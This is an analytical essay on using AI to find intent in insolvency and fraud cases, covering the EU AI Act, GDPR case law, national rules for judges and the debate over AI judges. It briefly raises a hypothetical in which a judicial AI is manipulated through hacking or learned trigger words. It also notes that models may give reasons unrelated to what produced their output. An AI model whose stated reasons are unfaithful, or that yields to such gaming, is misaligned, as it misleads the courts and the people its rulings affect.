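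| Case | Recorded fact | What the institution inferred | What the person had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | An unanswered form or a ticked option | Intentional misrepresentation | Appeal within 30 days |
| Dutch payment plans, February 2016 | A debt above 3,000 euros a year | Intent or gross negligence | Challenge a letter that gave no reasons |
| Dutch debt settlement | A debt above the threshold | Bad faith or culpable conduct | Ask for a review through a counsellor |
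| Post Office | A shortfall in Horizon | Dishonesty | Show that the computer was wrong |

Current AI could have prevented some of the errors. Quarterly wages don't show which week somebody worked, so a competent model would request the dates from the employer. It could read a claimant's own explanation instead of relying on a ticked box. Letters to Mendyk kept coming back as undeliverable, and a model could have paused her case until somebody found her address. It could also have compared unexplained shortfalls across Post Office branches and suggested that the software was at fault.

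A language model would have reduced the pressure that led to the Dutch rule. According to the inquiry, the aim was to deal quickly with 7,000 requests. A model could summarise that many files in a day, which would leave staff more time for the parents whose cases were unclear.

The lack of a hearing is harder to fix. Mendyk's account of her wages was not in the file, so reading the file more skillfully would not have uncovered it. An agency could use a model to ask people better questions, in plain language and at any hour, and some people might find that easier than a government phone line. This helps only if the questions reach the person and somebody who can change the result considers the answers. If the rule still treats silence as fraud, a person who never receives the message is no better off.

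Better prediction doesn't solve the proxy problem either. A model built to predict Dutch findings of intent would probably be trained on the labels from 2012 to 2019. Officials had looked for intent mainly in large debts, so the model would associate large debts with intent. It could predict the labels very accurately and still be wrong about which parents acted with intent. In Michigan, a model trained on the original findings would classify people who don't answer as fraudsters. The corrected findings would be better training data, but they exist only because the state reopened more than 60,000 cases.

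The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and an agency assigns that burden before it runs any program. Spanish law also shifts the burden when a director files late. But the legislature chose that presumption openly, and the director can rebut it before a judge. The Dutch threshold was an internal instruction, and parents could hardly rebut an assumption nobody had told them about.

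An insolvency office could repeat Michigan's mistake. Under Spanish law, failure to cooperate with the administrator is one ground for presuming that an insolvency is culpable. Suppose the administrator's software emails the building-supplies director a list of questions, waits ten days and records "no cooperation". The questions went to his company address, which stopped working when the company could no longer pay for its email. The record is correct only in the sense that no answer arrived, so somebody should phone him before anyone pleads the presumption.

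A more capable model could also make such a failure harder to find. The Dutch auditors could count the 920 empty findings because staff had entered the same short note in every file. If a language model had drafted the letters, each parent might have received a page of plausible reasons that mentioned their late notice, income and size of debt. The managers would still have decided the result in advance, but the auditors would have had to read 920 different explanations to discover it.

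## What do current laws allow AI to do in such cases?

The programs in Michigan and the Netherlands would probably fall outside the European Union's AI Act even today. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, such as "refuse if the debt exceeds 10,000 euros". However, EU data protection law would apply to a refusal letter that no employee had read. Anyone who wants to use AI to classify an insolvency therefore has to check both laws and the national rules for judges, which are often stricter.

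### Tools for judges under the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) bans a few practices and sets requirements for systems it classes as "high-risk". Point 8(a) of Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Courts may use such systems, but suppliers have to test and document them, and people have to oversee them.

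The most detailed interpretation so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission presented the draft in May 2026 and has no formal timetable for adopting it, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

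The Commission considers a system high-risk if it helps with either of the two tasks in point 8(a). This includes a program that drafts a judgment, even in a small claim, and one that analyses the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply. A program that searches the evidence or arranges documented events in a timeline is not high-risk, as long as it draws no conclusions from them.

In the building-supplies case, point 8(a) would cover a tool that reports that the bank's emails "amount to a promise of credit", but not one that lists them by date. A modern language model can do both, depending on what the judge types. But the classification depends on what the supplier intends the system for, so a general chatbot that a judge consults privately may not be high-risk. If a court deliberately turned such a chatbot into a judicial tool, article 25 could make the court responsible for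 a supplier's duties.

Recital 61 adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps to interpret the articles but is not binding by itself, so this wording does not ban automated judgments. No article of the Act requires a human to decide every case, so a firm prohibition has to come from another law.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Under article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

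- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The supplier decides whether its own system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A 2026 reform simplified the registration.

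The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly. A program may sort documents into fixed folders, but sorting them into "useful" and "less useful" is a value judgement. If a judge has drafted a judgment on the van sale and a program points out that the draft never mentions the wages, the program could be exempt because it improves completed work. If it also suggested that the wages disproved fraud, it would no longer be exempt.

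Suppliers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless parts. If one module counts the months of delay, another finds the family connection and a third compares prices, the Commission would assess them together when their combined output influences the decision. This partly answers the objection that modules doing mechanical tasks can settle a question of intent before the judge considers it. Adding a human reviewer does not make a high-risk system low-risk.

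A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. If a judge's tool scored the likelihood that the director meant to cheat his creditors, it would almost certainly be profiling him and so would be high-risk, however small a part the score played. The tool could report that the buyer was his brother without profiling him, but lowering a rating of his honesty for that reason would be profiling.

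### What human oversight means, and from when

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

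These duties make oversight possible, but article 14 sets no minimum time for reading a file and does not require a judge to form a view before seeing the output. A system could therefore comply with the article even if its users approve nearly every output.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the uses in point 8(a). They were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, partly because the technical standards were late.

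If a system is on the market or in use before that date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a court counts as a public authority here, it could install a drafting tool in November 2027 and, as long as the design doesn't change significantly, use it for more than two and a half years before having to meet article 14. Most of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and data protection law applies throughout.

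### Administrators, prosecutors and tax offices

The insolvency administrator is the hardest case. The commercial judge appoints the administrator, whose report may decide the outcome, so the administrator's software may seem to work on the court's behalf. The draft guidelines do not mention administrators, but they discuss court-appointed experts, who, unlike the parties and their lawyers, may act on a court's behalf when they carry out a specific task on its instructions and under its responsibility.

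A Spanish insolvency administrator resembles both someone acting for the court and a party to the case. The court appoints the administrator, but the Insolvency Act imposes the duty to write a classification report, and the European Commission does not treat someone who acts to comply with a legal obligation as acting for the authority. A report that proposes "culpable" also takes the form of a lawsuit, which makes the administrator look like a party. Point 8(a) therefore probably does not cover the administrator's tool for writing the report. That could change if the judge separately orders the administrator to analyse a particular set of payments.

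Strangely, the Act regulates a program that suggests precedents to a judge who will hear both sides, but probably not one that leads an administrator to propose classifying an insolvency as fortuitous, even though the judge may then have to close the file without a hearing. The Court of Justice could still interpret "on behalf of" more broadly, since those words are meant to stop people from avoiding the rules by outsourcing.

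Prosecutors come mainly under point 6, on law enforcement. It covers, among other things, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence or profile people in a criminal investigation or prosecution. If the commercial judge reports the van sale as a possible crime and a prosecutor uses a program to test whether the bank's email is genuine, that program is high-risk. The director's lawyer could run the same program on that email in the civil case without any high-risk duties.

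The argument that point 6 also covers the Spanish classification itself seems weak, because point 6 requires a law enforcement authority to be involved and prosecutors no longer take part in Spanish classifications. The argument relies on how courts decide whether an offence is criminal in EU law. They consider the purpose of the rule and the severity of the penalty as well as the national label, and a disqualification of up to fifteen years is partly punitive.

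Under Recital 59, tax authorities that use AI in administrative proceedings fall outside the law enforcement category. A tax office that uses AI to find unpaid VAT has no high-risk duties under point 6, but it may have them if it uses AI to profile people while investigating tax crimes. Tax offices are often large creditors, and creditors can send the administrator allegations of culpable conduct. An insolvency file could therefore include a suspicion based on a score from an administrative system that was subject to none of the high-risk safeguards.

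### Suspicious companies and suspicious people

Article 5 bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Recital 42 explains that people should be judged on what they have actually done, and that the ban does not cover analytics that use suspicious transactions to assess the likelihood of financial fraud by companies.

The ban therefore does not cover most methods for searching a company's accounts. A program may flag the sale of the vans because they went for 36% of book value, but it may not use the director's age, divorce and neighbourhood to predict that he will commit insolvency fraud. The ban also does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

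The distinction between company and person is less clear in a small business. The European Commission accepts that detecting suspicious transactions generally falls outside the profiling category in point 6, even if the transactions can be linked to individuals. But it considers the case borderline once a supplier adds names and other personal data, and treats the system as high-risk if it assesses personal characteristics. A self-employed builder has no separate company, so nearly every transaction is also information about him. The ban concerns crimes, so it would not directly stop a tool that predicts only a civil ruling of "culpable".

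### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A country could therefore try to authorise some automated rulings by statute, but it would still have to respect the right to a fair trial.

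In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for institutions to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by simply having an employee sign a letter. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

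The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. If only the bank's last step counted as the decision, the customer would have no effective protection, because the agency would not be the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

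The ruling fits some insolvency cases better than others. Suppose a supplier's program gives the building-supplies director a culpability score of 82 out of 100, and the administrator proposes "culpable" for every score above 70. If the director contests the report and the judge hears him, the bank's officials and the brother, it is hard to say that the judgment draws strongly on the score. If the director never answers, the judge has five days to give judgment on a report based largely on the score. The director would then have a much better argument that the program had made the decision.

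That argument is still uncertain. *SCHUFA* concerned private contracts, whereas here a judge must give a reasoned decision before the score can have any legal effect. Someone would also have to prove how the administrator had used the score. If the administrator had proposed "culpable" for 98 of the last 100 directors with scores above 70, that would be good evidence, but people outside the administrator's office might not be able to obtain the figures.

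A score about a company alone may not be personal data, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. Once an administrator uses the score to name a director as responsible, it is hard to argue that it does not relate to that director. In criminal investigations, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR and contains a similar rule on automated decisions.

### The right to an explanation

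Where article 22 applies, article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check found her creditworthiness too low.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every computing step would be enough. Showing how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company says the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

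In the van case, the supplier might have to explain that the low price added 30 points to the score and the family connection 15, and that a sale to a stranger at the same price would have scored 67, below the administrator's threshold. The director could use this, for example by showing that a dealer had offered even less or that the program had compared the price with an outdated book value. But the explanation would show only how the program reached 82, not that the score had anything to do with what he intended.

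He also gets this explanation only if the score counts as an automated decision. An administrator who treats it as one factor among many may owe him much less. Once the high-risk rules apply, article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions based on it. That will help him challenge a court's tool, but probably not the administrator's.

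### Spain's rules for judges

Spain has gone further than the AI Act. *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), issued by the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, the judiciary's governing council, has applied to judges since 30 January 2026. It allows them to use AI only as support, and only with systems that the justice authorities or the council have supplied.

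Judges may use those systems to search for law and precedents, organise and analyse the documents in a case, and produce summaries or internal working drafts. They may also use draft judgments produced by the systems. The instruction keeps the digital justice law's conditions, including that the system may produce a draft only at the judge's request, and also requires the judge to review the draft in a "personal, complete and critical" way.

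Judges may not delegate to AI the decision, the evaluation of facts or evidence, or the interpretation of the law. They may not use AI to profile or classify people, predict behaviour or assess risks unless the law expressly permits it. They may use an outside chatbot to study open sources, such as published legislation, but must never put case data into it. Judges who break the rules may face disciplinary or other liability.

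The instruction also states that AI drafts are never automated decisions. This is reasonable as a description of what should happen, but it cannot settle whether a draft counts as an automated decision under the GDPR, because a national council cannot change the meaning of EU law. In *SCHUFA*, the Court looked at how strongly people relied on the output, so the instruction's label would offer little protection if a judge signed forty drafts in an afternoon.

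According to the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, Spain already has several projects to generate draft judgments, including one in the commercial courts, which also handle insolvencies. *Inteligencia artificial, justicia y Estado de Derecho* (Perich Señé and Sánchez Pérez, 2026) describes tools for Spanish courts that range from document management to help with draft decisions.

### Other countries

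Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves for the judge every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, on the evaluation of facts and evidence, and on the ruling itself. In an Italian bankruptcy trial, a program therefore could not determine whether the director acted intentionally or only negligently.

Italian administrators are usually lawyers or accountants, so article 13 may matter more to them. It limits AI in the intellectual professions to supporting work and requires professionals to tell their clients about the AI they use. An administrator has no client in the ordinary sense, and the article does not specify whom to tell instead.

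Colombia's leading authority is the Constitutional Court's ruling T-323 of 2024, which concerned a judge who consulted ChatGPT after reaching a decision about medical care for a child with autism. The court accepted this but set conditions for future use, including that judges must disclose any use of AI, verify its answers and protect personal data. It also asked the judiciary's governing council for guidelines. Article 11 of Law 2437 of 2024 specifically covers AI in insolvency proceedings. Permission to use a tool in those proceedings does not remove the limits in T-323, so the judge still has to do the reasoning.

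England and Wales rely on guidance. The October 2025 version for judges makes them personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It describes AI as potentially useful for summaries and administrative work, but advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis or for research they cannot verify. In India, the Kerala High Court's 2025 policy for lower courts in the state is much stricter and forbids using AI to reach any finding or judgment.

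| Rule | Forbids | Allows | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Leaving facts, evidence, law or the ruling to AI | Organising court services, simplifying judicial work | Ministry approval of tools in ordinary courts until the AI Act fully applies |
| Spain, Instruction 2/2026 | Delegated decisions, unauthorised profiling, case data in outside tools | Research, summaries, draft judgments | Official tools and a personal, complete and critical review |
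| Colombia, T-323 of 2024 | Replacing the judge's reasoning | AI as support | Disclosure, verification and privacy |
| England and Wales, 2025 guidance | Private information in public chatbots | Summaries and administrative work | Personal responsibility and checks for accuracy |
| Kerala, 2025 policy | AI findings, orders and judgments | Approved tools for limited support | Human verification and a record of each use |

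Under all the rules, the judge must remain responsible, and UNESCO's non-binding guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, take the same position. The rules differ more on what the parties are told. Colombia expects judges to disclose their use of AI. English judges generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and the Spanish instruction does not require judges to tell the parties. A company director in Spain could therefore receive a judgment that began as an AI draft and have no reason to ask how carefully anyone had reviewed it.

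Most of these rules also bind only judges, so they do not reach the administrator's office.

### Four uses in the building-supplies case

The table shows how the EU and Spanish rules apply to four possible uses of AI in the case. The AI Act entries assume that the high-risk duties already apply.

| Use | EU law | Spanish law |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's program puts the bank's emails in date order | Not high-risk if it draws no conclusions | Allowed with an official tool |
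| The administrator's program gives the director a culpability score | Probably not high-risk under point 8(a), but possibly an automated decision if others draw strongly on the score | Outside the instruction for judges, though the report must be reasoned and documented |
| The judge's program drafts a judgment that finds gross negligence | High-risk, with no exemption | Allowed if the judge asks for the draft and reviews it personally, completely and critically |
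| The judge's program estimates the probability that the director intended fraud | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles him | Forbidden unless a law expressly permits it |

As the last two rows show, Spanish judges may ask for a draft but not a score, yet a draft stating that the director "must have known" his creditors would lose contains much the same assessment as a score of 80%. The difference is arguably justified because the judge can compare the reasons in a draft with the emails and testimony, whereas a percentage comes with no reasons to check. But the instruction also forbids judges to delegate the evaluation of evidence. The safest way to satisfy both rules is for the judge to decide what the director knew before asking for a draft that sets out that finding.

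The administrator's score is subject to the fewest rules. A score alone would not satisfy the Insolvency Act, but an administrator who bases a proposal on it can easily find other reasons to give, such as the late filing and the missing accounts. The administrator might then leave the score out of the report. The director could ask the administrator for the data held on him and for the logic of any automated decision, but his lawyer would first have to suspect that there had been one.

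## Why should a human make the finding, and how strong are the reasons?

Italy and Spain reserve the evaluation of evidence for human judges, but legislatures can change such rules, and AI keeps getting better and cheaper. Whether legislatures should change them depends on why a human makes the finding. Some of the usual reasons are objections to current models, while others would apply even to a program that never made a mistake.

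### The case for letting AI decide

People in a dispute want a ruling that is correct, consistent, quick and affordable. If a program can provide such rulings at least as well as an average judge, and nothing else about a judge matters for its own sake, courts should use the program. Most of the disagreement is about the second condition.

Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) reproduces the lawyer Zoe McCallum's speech in favour of AI judges at a conference debate, so it is deliberately one-sided. She argues that a program familiar with every judgment would be more consistent and could clear backlogs. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,000 cases waiting at the end of 2025, and some people wait three to five years for a trial. She also cites a study in which judges granted parole more often just after lunch, though she admits in her notes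 that other researchers dispute it. The evidence of hindsight bias among legal professionals who assess directors is more relevant to insolvency.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues from predictability. He imagines a new country in which people write the laws and a state-run language model applies them. The model could also give advisory opinions, so the building-supplies director could describe the van sale before signing and find out whether it would count as fraudulent. This would help an honest director a good deal, but a dishonest one could keep rewording his description until he got a favourable opinion.

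Consistency also has a drawback. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, an article on English construction disputes, notes that human bias varies from one decision-maker to the next, whereas a single model would repeat its own bias everywhere. In an invented example, judges wrongly blame 150 of 1,000 innocent directors, more or less at random, while a model wrongly blames only 100, all of whom dealt mainly in cash. If 200 of the 1,000 directors dealt mainly in cash, the model raises their risk of being wrongly blamed from 15% to 50% and lowers everyone else's to zero. The model makes fewer mistakes overall, but few people who run a cash business would consider it fairer.

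### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Volokh (2019) proposes a competition to test whether a program is as good as a judge. The program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, then reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. Volokh measures persuasion because experts often disagree about which ruling is correct.

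He compares the next step to promotion in a law firm. Partners check every draft by a junior lawyer until they trust that lawyer's work, and they stop checking after the promotion. Courts could likewise review a program's rulings until they trust them, then let it decide without reviewing each one.

A persuasive opinion can still be wrong about what happened, so Volokh proposes a separate test for findings of fact. The program and experienced judges receive documents and recordings of testimony, in which some witnesses lie, some tell the truth and some are mistaken. The organisers choose cases where they know the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence turned up later. The program passes if it finds the truth at least as often as the judges do.

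Any court that wants a program to make findings of intent should insist on the test for facts, because a well-written opinion is poor evidence that the director was lying. Few dishonest directors leave an admission, so suitable test cases are hard to find, and the directors who do leave one may be easier to catch than more careful ones. Volokh accepts that the test cases would not be typical, but sees no reason to trust the program less than human judges in the remaining cases. This is partly fair, since judges have never had to pass such a test. But a program that is better than judges at detecting careless liars could still be worse at detecting careful ones, and the test would not reveal this.

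Volokh's main practical worry is that somebody might manipulate the program, either by hacking it or by discovering that certain irrelevant words in a submission tend to lead to a favourable ruling. An insolvency administrator who files reports every month would have many chances to learn those words, while most directors appear only once.

### Someone to answer for the blame

When a court finds intent, it tells a director, and anyone who might employ him, that he did something wrong. If the state may blame people only through someone who can take responsibility for the judgment, and a program cannot take responsibility, a human has to make the finding.

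Chakravarti (2026), in *AI is showing up in court cases*, defends a version of this argument for criminal juries. She thinks the risk of harming an innocent person should weigh on jurors, and that bearing this weight is part of judging. Meliniotis requires a "responsible human author" who can own the result. He distinguishes responsibility from liability, because judges and arbitrators rarely pay damages for their mistakes but still put their names to their decisions and can be criticised for them. He regards making the developer responsible instead as a legal fiction.

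Volokh replies that a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable only as means to fair, sound and efficient results. If a program produces better results without them, a director gains little from having a judge who is troubled by the decision, and an innocent director would surely prefer being cleared by a machine to being condemned by a conscientious judge.

Answerability matters more once a mistake has happened. The director can point to a named judge who believed the wrong witness, and may be able to complain to the body that supervises judges. If a program made the finding, the court could blame the supplier, and the supplier could blame the training data. The argument therefore still holds despite Volokh's reply, but it has to be weighed against accuracy. A small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting for an answerable judge, but a large one would be hard to justify to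 the people it harmed.

The argument also requires the answerable decision-maker to have considered the particular director, not just signed the finding. Human managers set the Dutch 3,000-euro threshold, but nobody had considered the individual parents.

### Can the accused change the decision-maker's mind?

An accused person must be able to answer the accusation, and the answer matters little if it cannot change the result. Critics of AI judges add that a program only simulates listening, so nobody can really answer an accusation before an AI judge. Meliniotis bases this argument on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that legitimate decisions come from an exchange of reasons between people. He also cites research showing that people accept a defeat more readily if they believe the decision-maker listened to them.

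The objection applies to Michigan's MiDAS program, which could disregard a claimant's denial. It applies less well to language models, which respond to arguments, sometimes too readily. A model can answer every point in a director's letter that a judge with a full list might only skim. A fair hearing depends on which arguments change the result. If an email from the bank changes it and a more expensive lawyer does not, the director has had a better hearing than some courts provide. Researchers can test for this, so better models could largely remove the objection.

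The director may still feel that nobody heard him. That feeling deserves respect, but it may fade as people get used to AI judges. Volokh expects that they will, and points to Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation, which rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978.

### Reasons that produced the decision

A director needs to know the real reasons for a ruling so that he can contest them. A language model may justify its result with reasons other than those that produced it. The director could then use his appeal to refute a reason that had no effect on the ruling.

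In the South African judgment *FJL v TGO* of July 2026, Justice Ingrid Opperman wrote that a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered view, and that the constitutional right to a fair hearing would be breached if the true decision-maker was a machine. According to ITWeb's *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, an acting judge's earlier ruling in a family case contained eleven discrepancies, including a citation of a case that did not exist. Opperman made no finding on whether the acting judge had used AI.

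Who drafts the ruling matters less than who makes the finding. As a young assistant, the ITWeb article's author drafted an arbitration award following the arbitrator's views and directions. The losing company objected, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to this kind of help.

Human judges, like AI, can be criticised for giving reasons that may not be their true ones. Volokh thinks that people often cannot tell why they believed a witness, and McCallum, in the speech on Inforrm, says that judges mostly construct their reasons after deciding. She hopes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, will eventually make a model's reasons easier to trace than a judge's. Researchers can already rerun a case through a model with one detail changed, whereas a judge would remember the first hearing. The demand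 for true reasons is therefore a weaker argument against AI than it seems, and it could one day count in AI's favour.

Volokh's own solution is less attractive. He would have the program choose the result it can defend most persuasively, without claiming that its argument explains how it reached that result. That may be good enough for a point of law. But in the van case, a good model could write one convincing opinion that the director was hiding assets and another that he was trying to pay wages, and the better-written opinion could be wrong.

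### Understanding another person's mind

A judge deciding whether the director believed the bank tries to see the situation as the director saw it. If only someone who has hoped, worried and made bad decisions can do this, no program can. Chakravarti writes that jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place. Meliniotis uses Aristotle's term *phronesis*, the practical wisdom that lets a person see which facts matter. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* cites Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes, who object that AI judges lack empathy and so could not respond as well as human judges to the emotions behind a case.

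Personal experience probably helps, but it can also mislead. Most judges have never had to find wages for fourteen people by Friday, and a cautious judge who would never sell a van so cheaply may conclude that only a cheat would. Volokh adds that the parties need compassionate judgments, which may not require a compassionate judge. His test for findings of fact could settle much of this disagreement. If a program with no feelings recognised honest directors more reliably than judges did, insisting on a judge with feelings would mean blaming more innocent people.

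Chakravarti's point about doubt is harder to test. She argues that a program measures how much uncertainty there is, but jurors must also ask what kind it is, since some doubts call for more discussion and others show that the evidence is too weak. A 70% probability that the director lied does not indicate whether the court should hear the bank's employee first. But a modern model can suggest calling that employee, so this difference is probably smaller than she thinks.

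### A judge's office and a supplier's product

A court may take a director's money and bar him from running companies because the law has appointed an independent judge to decide his case. On this argument, an AI system's output has no authority over him, however accurate it is, because nobody has appointed the system and its supplier can change it at any time.

Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, says that AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he acknowledges that some people disagree. He calls the right to a human decision in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases "deeply entrenched" and says that only legislation could change it. Appleby (2026), in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes judges as "key constitutional actors",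 a status that no software supplier has. The retired UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption also believes that AI should never replace human judges, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

But judges have authority only because the law gave it to them, and a legislature could give it to a program. Volokh accepts that the United States would need constitutional changes first, and thinks such a step should have very broad support. The entrenched right is thus a good reason not to drift into machine rulings for convenience, but it does not show that a legislature would be wrong to choose them openly. Vos himself treats the law as unfinished, and in an earlier speech, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025), he asked whether to amend the Convention to protect people in the machine age.

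Independence is harder to create by statute. The tax office is often a large creditor, so a government that ran the model would have a financial interest in many of its rulings. A private supplier might be a party to lawsuits in the same courts. A legislature could require a fixed version of the program, public tests and an operator outside the government, much as it protects judges from dismissal. Those safeguards might be enough, but improving the model would not provide them.

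### Which reasons would better models weaken?

Meliniotis warns that any case against AI tribunals based on current faults won't last long. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, also considers AI structurally unfit to make judicial decisions, even though it can sound like a judge. The table sorts the five reasons above and the two common complaints about error and poor explanation.

| Reason for a human | Would better models weaken it? | Is it stronger for intent than for a debt calculation? |
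|---|---|---|
| AI makes too many errors | Yes | Yes, because errors about intent are harder to detect |
| AI explains its results badly | Yes | Yes, because anyone can follow a sum |
| Someone must answer for the blame | No | Yes, because a sum blames nobody |
| The accused must be able to change the result | Mostly | Yes, because the defence is usually an explanation |
| The stated reasons must be the real ones | Partly | Yes, because anyone can redo a sum |
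| Judging a mind requires experience of having one | Yes, if AI passes a good test of fact-finding | Yes, because a sum involves no state of mind |
| Authority needs appointment and independence | No, though legislation could | No, because courts enforce both |

The argument from authority applies to calculations too, which is awkward for its supporters because algorithms already do some of this work. Meliniotis explains that in England's online system for money claims, an algorithm sets the instalments when a debtor admits a debt and asks for time to pay. A dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. Cabrera Fernández (2024), in *Aplicación de la Inteligencia Artificial a la toma de decisiones judiciales*, reports that Spain's Ministry of Justice used an algorithm in 2022 to cancel the records of more than 40,000 criminal cases in under ten days. She thinks that AI's use in judging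 is limited because it can't give reasons, but that simple cases might not need them.

If the lack of an appointment were decisive, these systems would also be illegitimate. They seem acceptable because the facts are on record, nobody is accused of anything new and, in the English system, a judge is available. A finding of intent differs mainly because it blames someone and depends so much on that person's explanation. The same is true of a finding of gross negligence, so a Spanish court could not avoid the problem by letting a program decide only whether a director was grossly negligent.

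### When a human ruling takes years

Article 6 also guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time", so anyone who relies on it to demand a human judge must take a five-year wait seriously. Delay also makes human findings less accurate. After four years, the bank's employee may have moved abroad, and the two brothers may sincerely remember the van sale in the way that suits them. The judge would still be answerable and properly appointed, but the director's chance to explain himself would be worth much less.

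In most courts, the wait for a judge can be shortened without having a machine make the finding. A government can appoint more judges, and AI can reduce the backlog by preparing cases, as the trial in Pakistan suggests. If slow file preparation causes the backlog, that is a reason to automate the preparation.

Where the wait really is that long, a provisional ruling on money might be a reasonable compromise. Under English construction law, a human adjudicator already makes provisional rulings, typically within 28 days, that bind the parties until a court or arbitrator gives a final decision. A legislature could similarly let a program order provisional repayment of the 55,000 euros that creditors lost if the vans were worth 95,000. A judge would later decide whether the director meant to cheat anyone and whether to disqualify him. If the program was wrong, the court can return the money,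 provided somebody has kept it safe, but a damaged reputation is much harder to repair.

### A director who wants the machine and creditors who do not

Suppose the building-supplies director has been offered a job managing a warehouse, but the employer will not wait two years for the court to rule. The director cannot afford a lawyer and would gladly accept a program's ruling this afternoon.

Vos would allow machine rulings where people give "freely and fully informed consent". He points out that people already accept some machine rulings. eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, though a human arbitrator reviews its draft awards. Vos sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties choosing such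 a method.

The director's consent is more doubtful. It is hardly free if the alternative is two years without work, and hardly informed if nobody can tell him how often the program misjudges honest directors. But people also settle ordinary lawsuits because they are short of money and unsure of the outcome, so these doubts alone do not justify overriding his choice.

Meliniotis thinks that parties cannot waive the need for a responsible human author, and that English courts should refuse to enforce a promise to accept whatever a program decides. He would still let courts enforce a settlement the parties reached after seeing the program's output, because people would then have made the binding decision.

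A bigger obstacle is that the case affects people other than the director. A supplier who is owed 90,000 euros also has a right to a fair hearing, and may want a judge to question the brother in person. Two companies in an arbitration have both agreed to the procedure, but an insolvency may involve dozens of creditors who have not. Disqualification also protects people who will do business with the director in future, and nobody can ask for their consent now.

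The creditors' objection is still weaker than the director's would be if their preferences were reversed, because nobody is accusing the creditors of anything and so they cannot rely on the argument about blame. They can demand a proper hearing and an independent tribunal. But if the program had passed a good test of fact-finding and the case would have to wait years for a judge, those demands might mainly delay a ruling the creditors expected to lose.

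In Spain, the director could get much of the speed he wants without a machine deciding the case. He and the administrator could both consult a model, compare its estimates and, with the judge's approval, settle the financial side for, say, 60,000 euros. The judge would still have to decide whether the insolvency was culpable and how long any disqualification should last, but that hearing could be much shorter with the money settled.

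## When does human review make a real difference?

A judge who signs whatever a program proposes has decided the case in name only. In a speech in November 2026, Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, argued that automation bias grows as AI becomes more reliable, because people accept answers from a machine that is usually right. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, he warned that the human who is supposed to check the machine in court could gradually become a rubber stamp.

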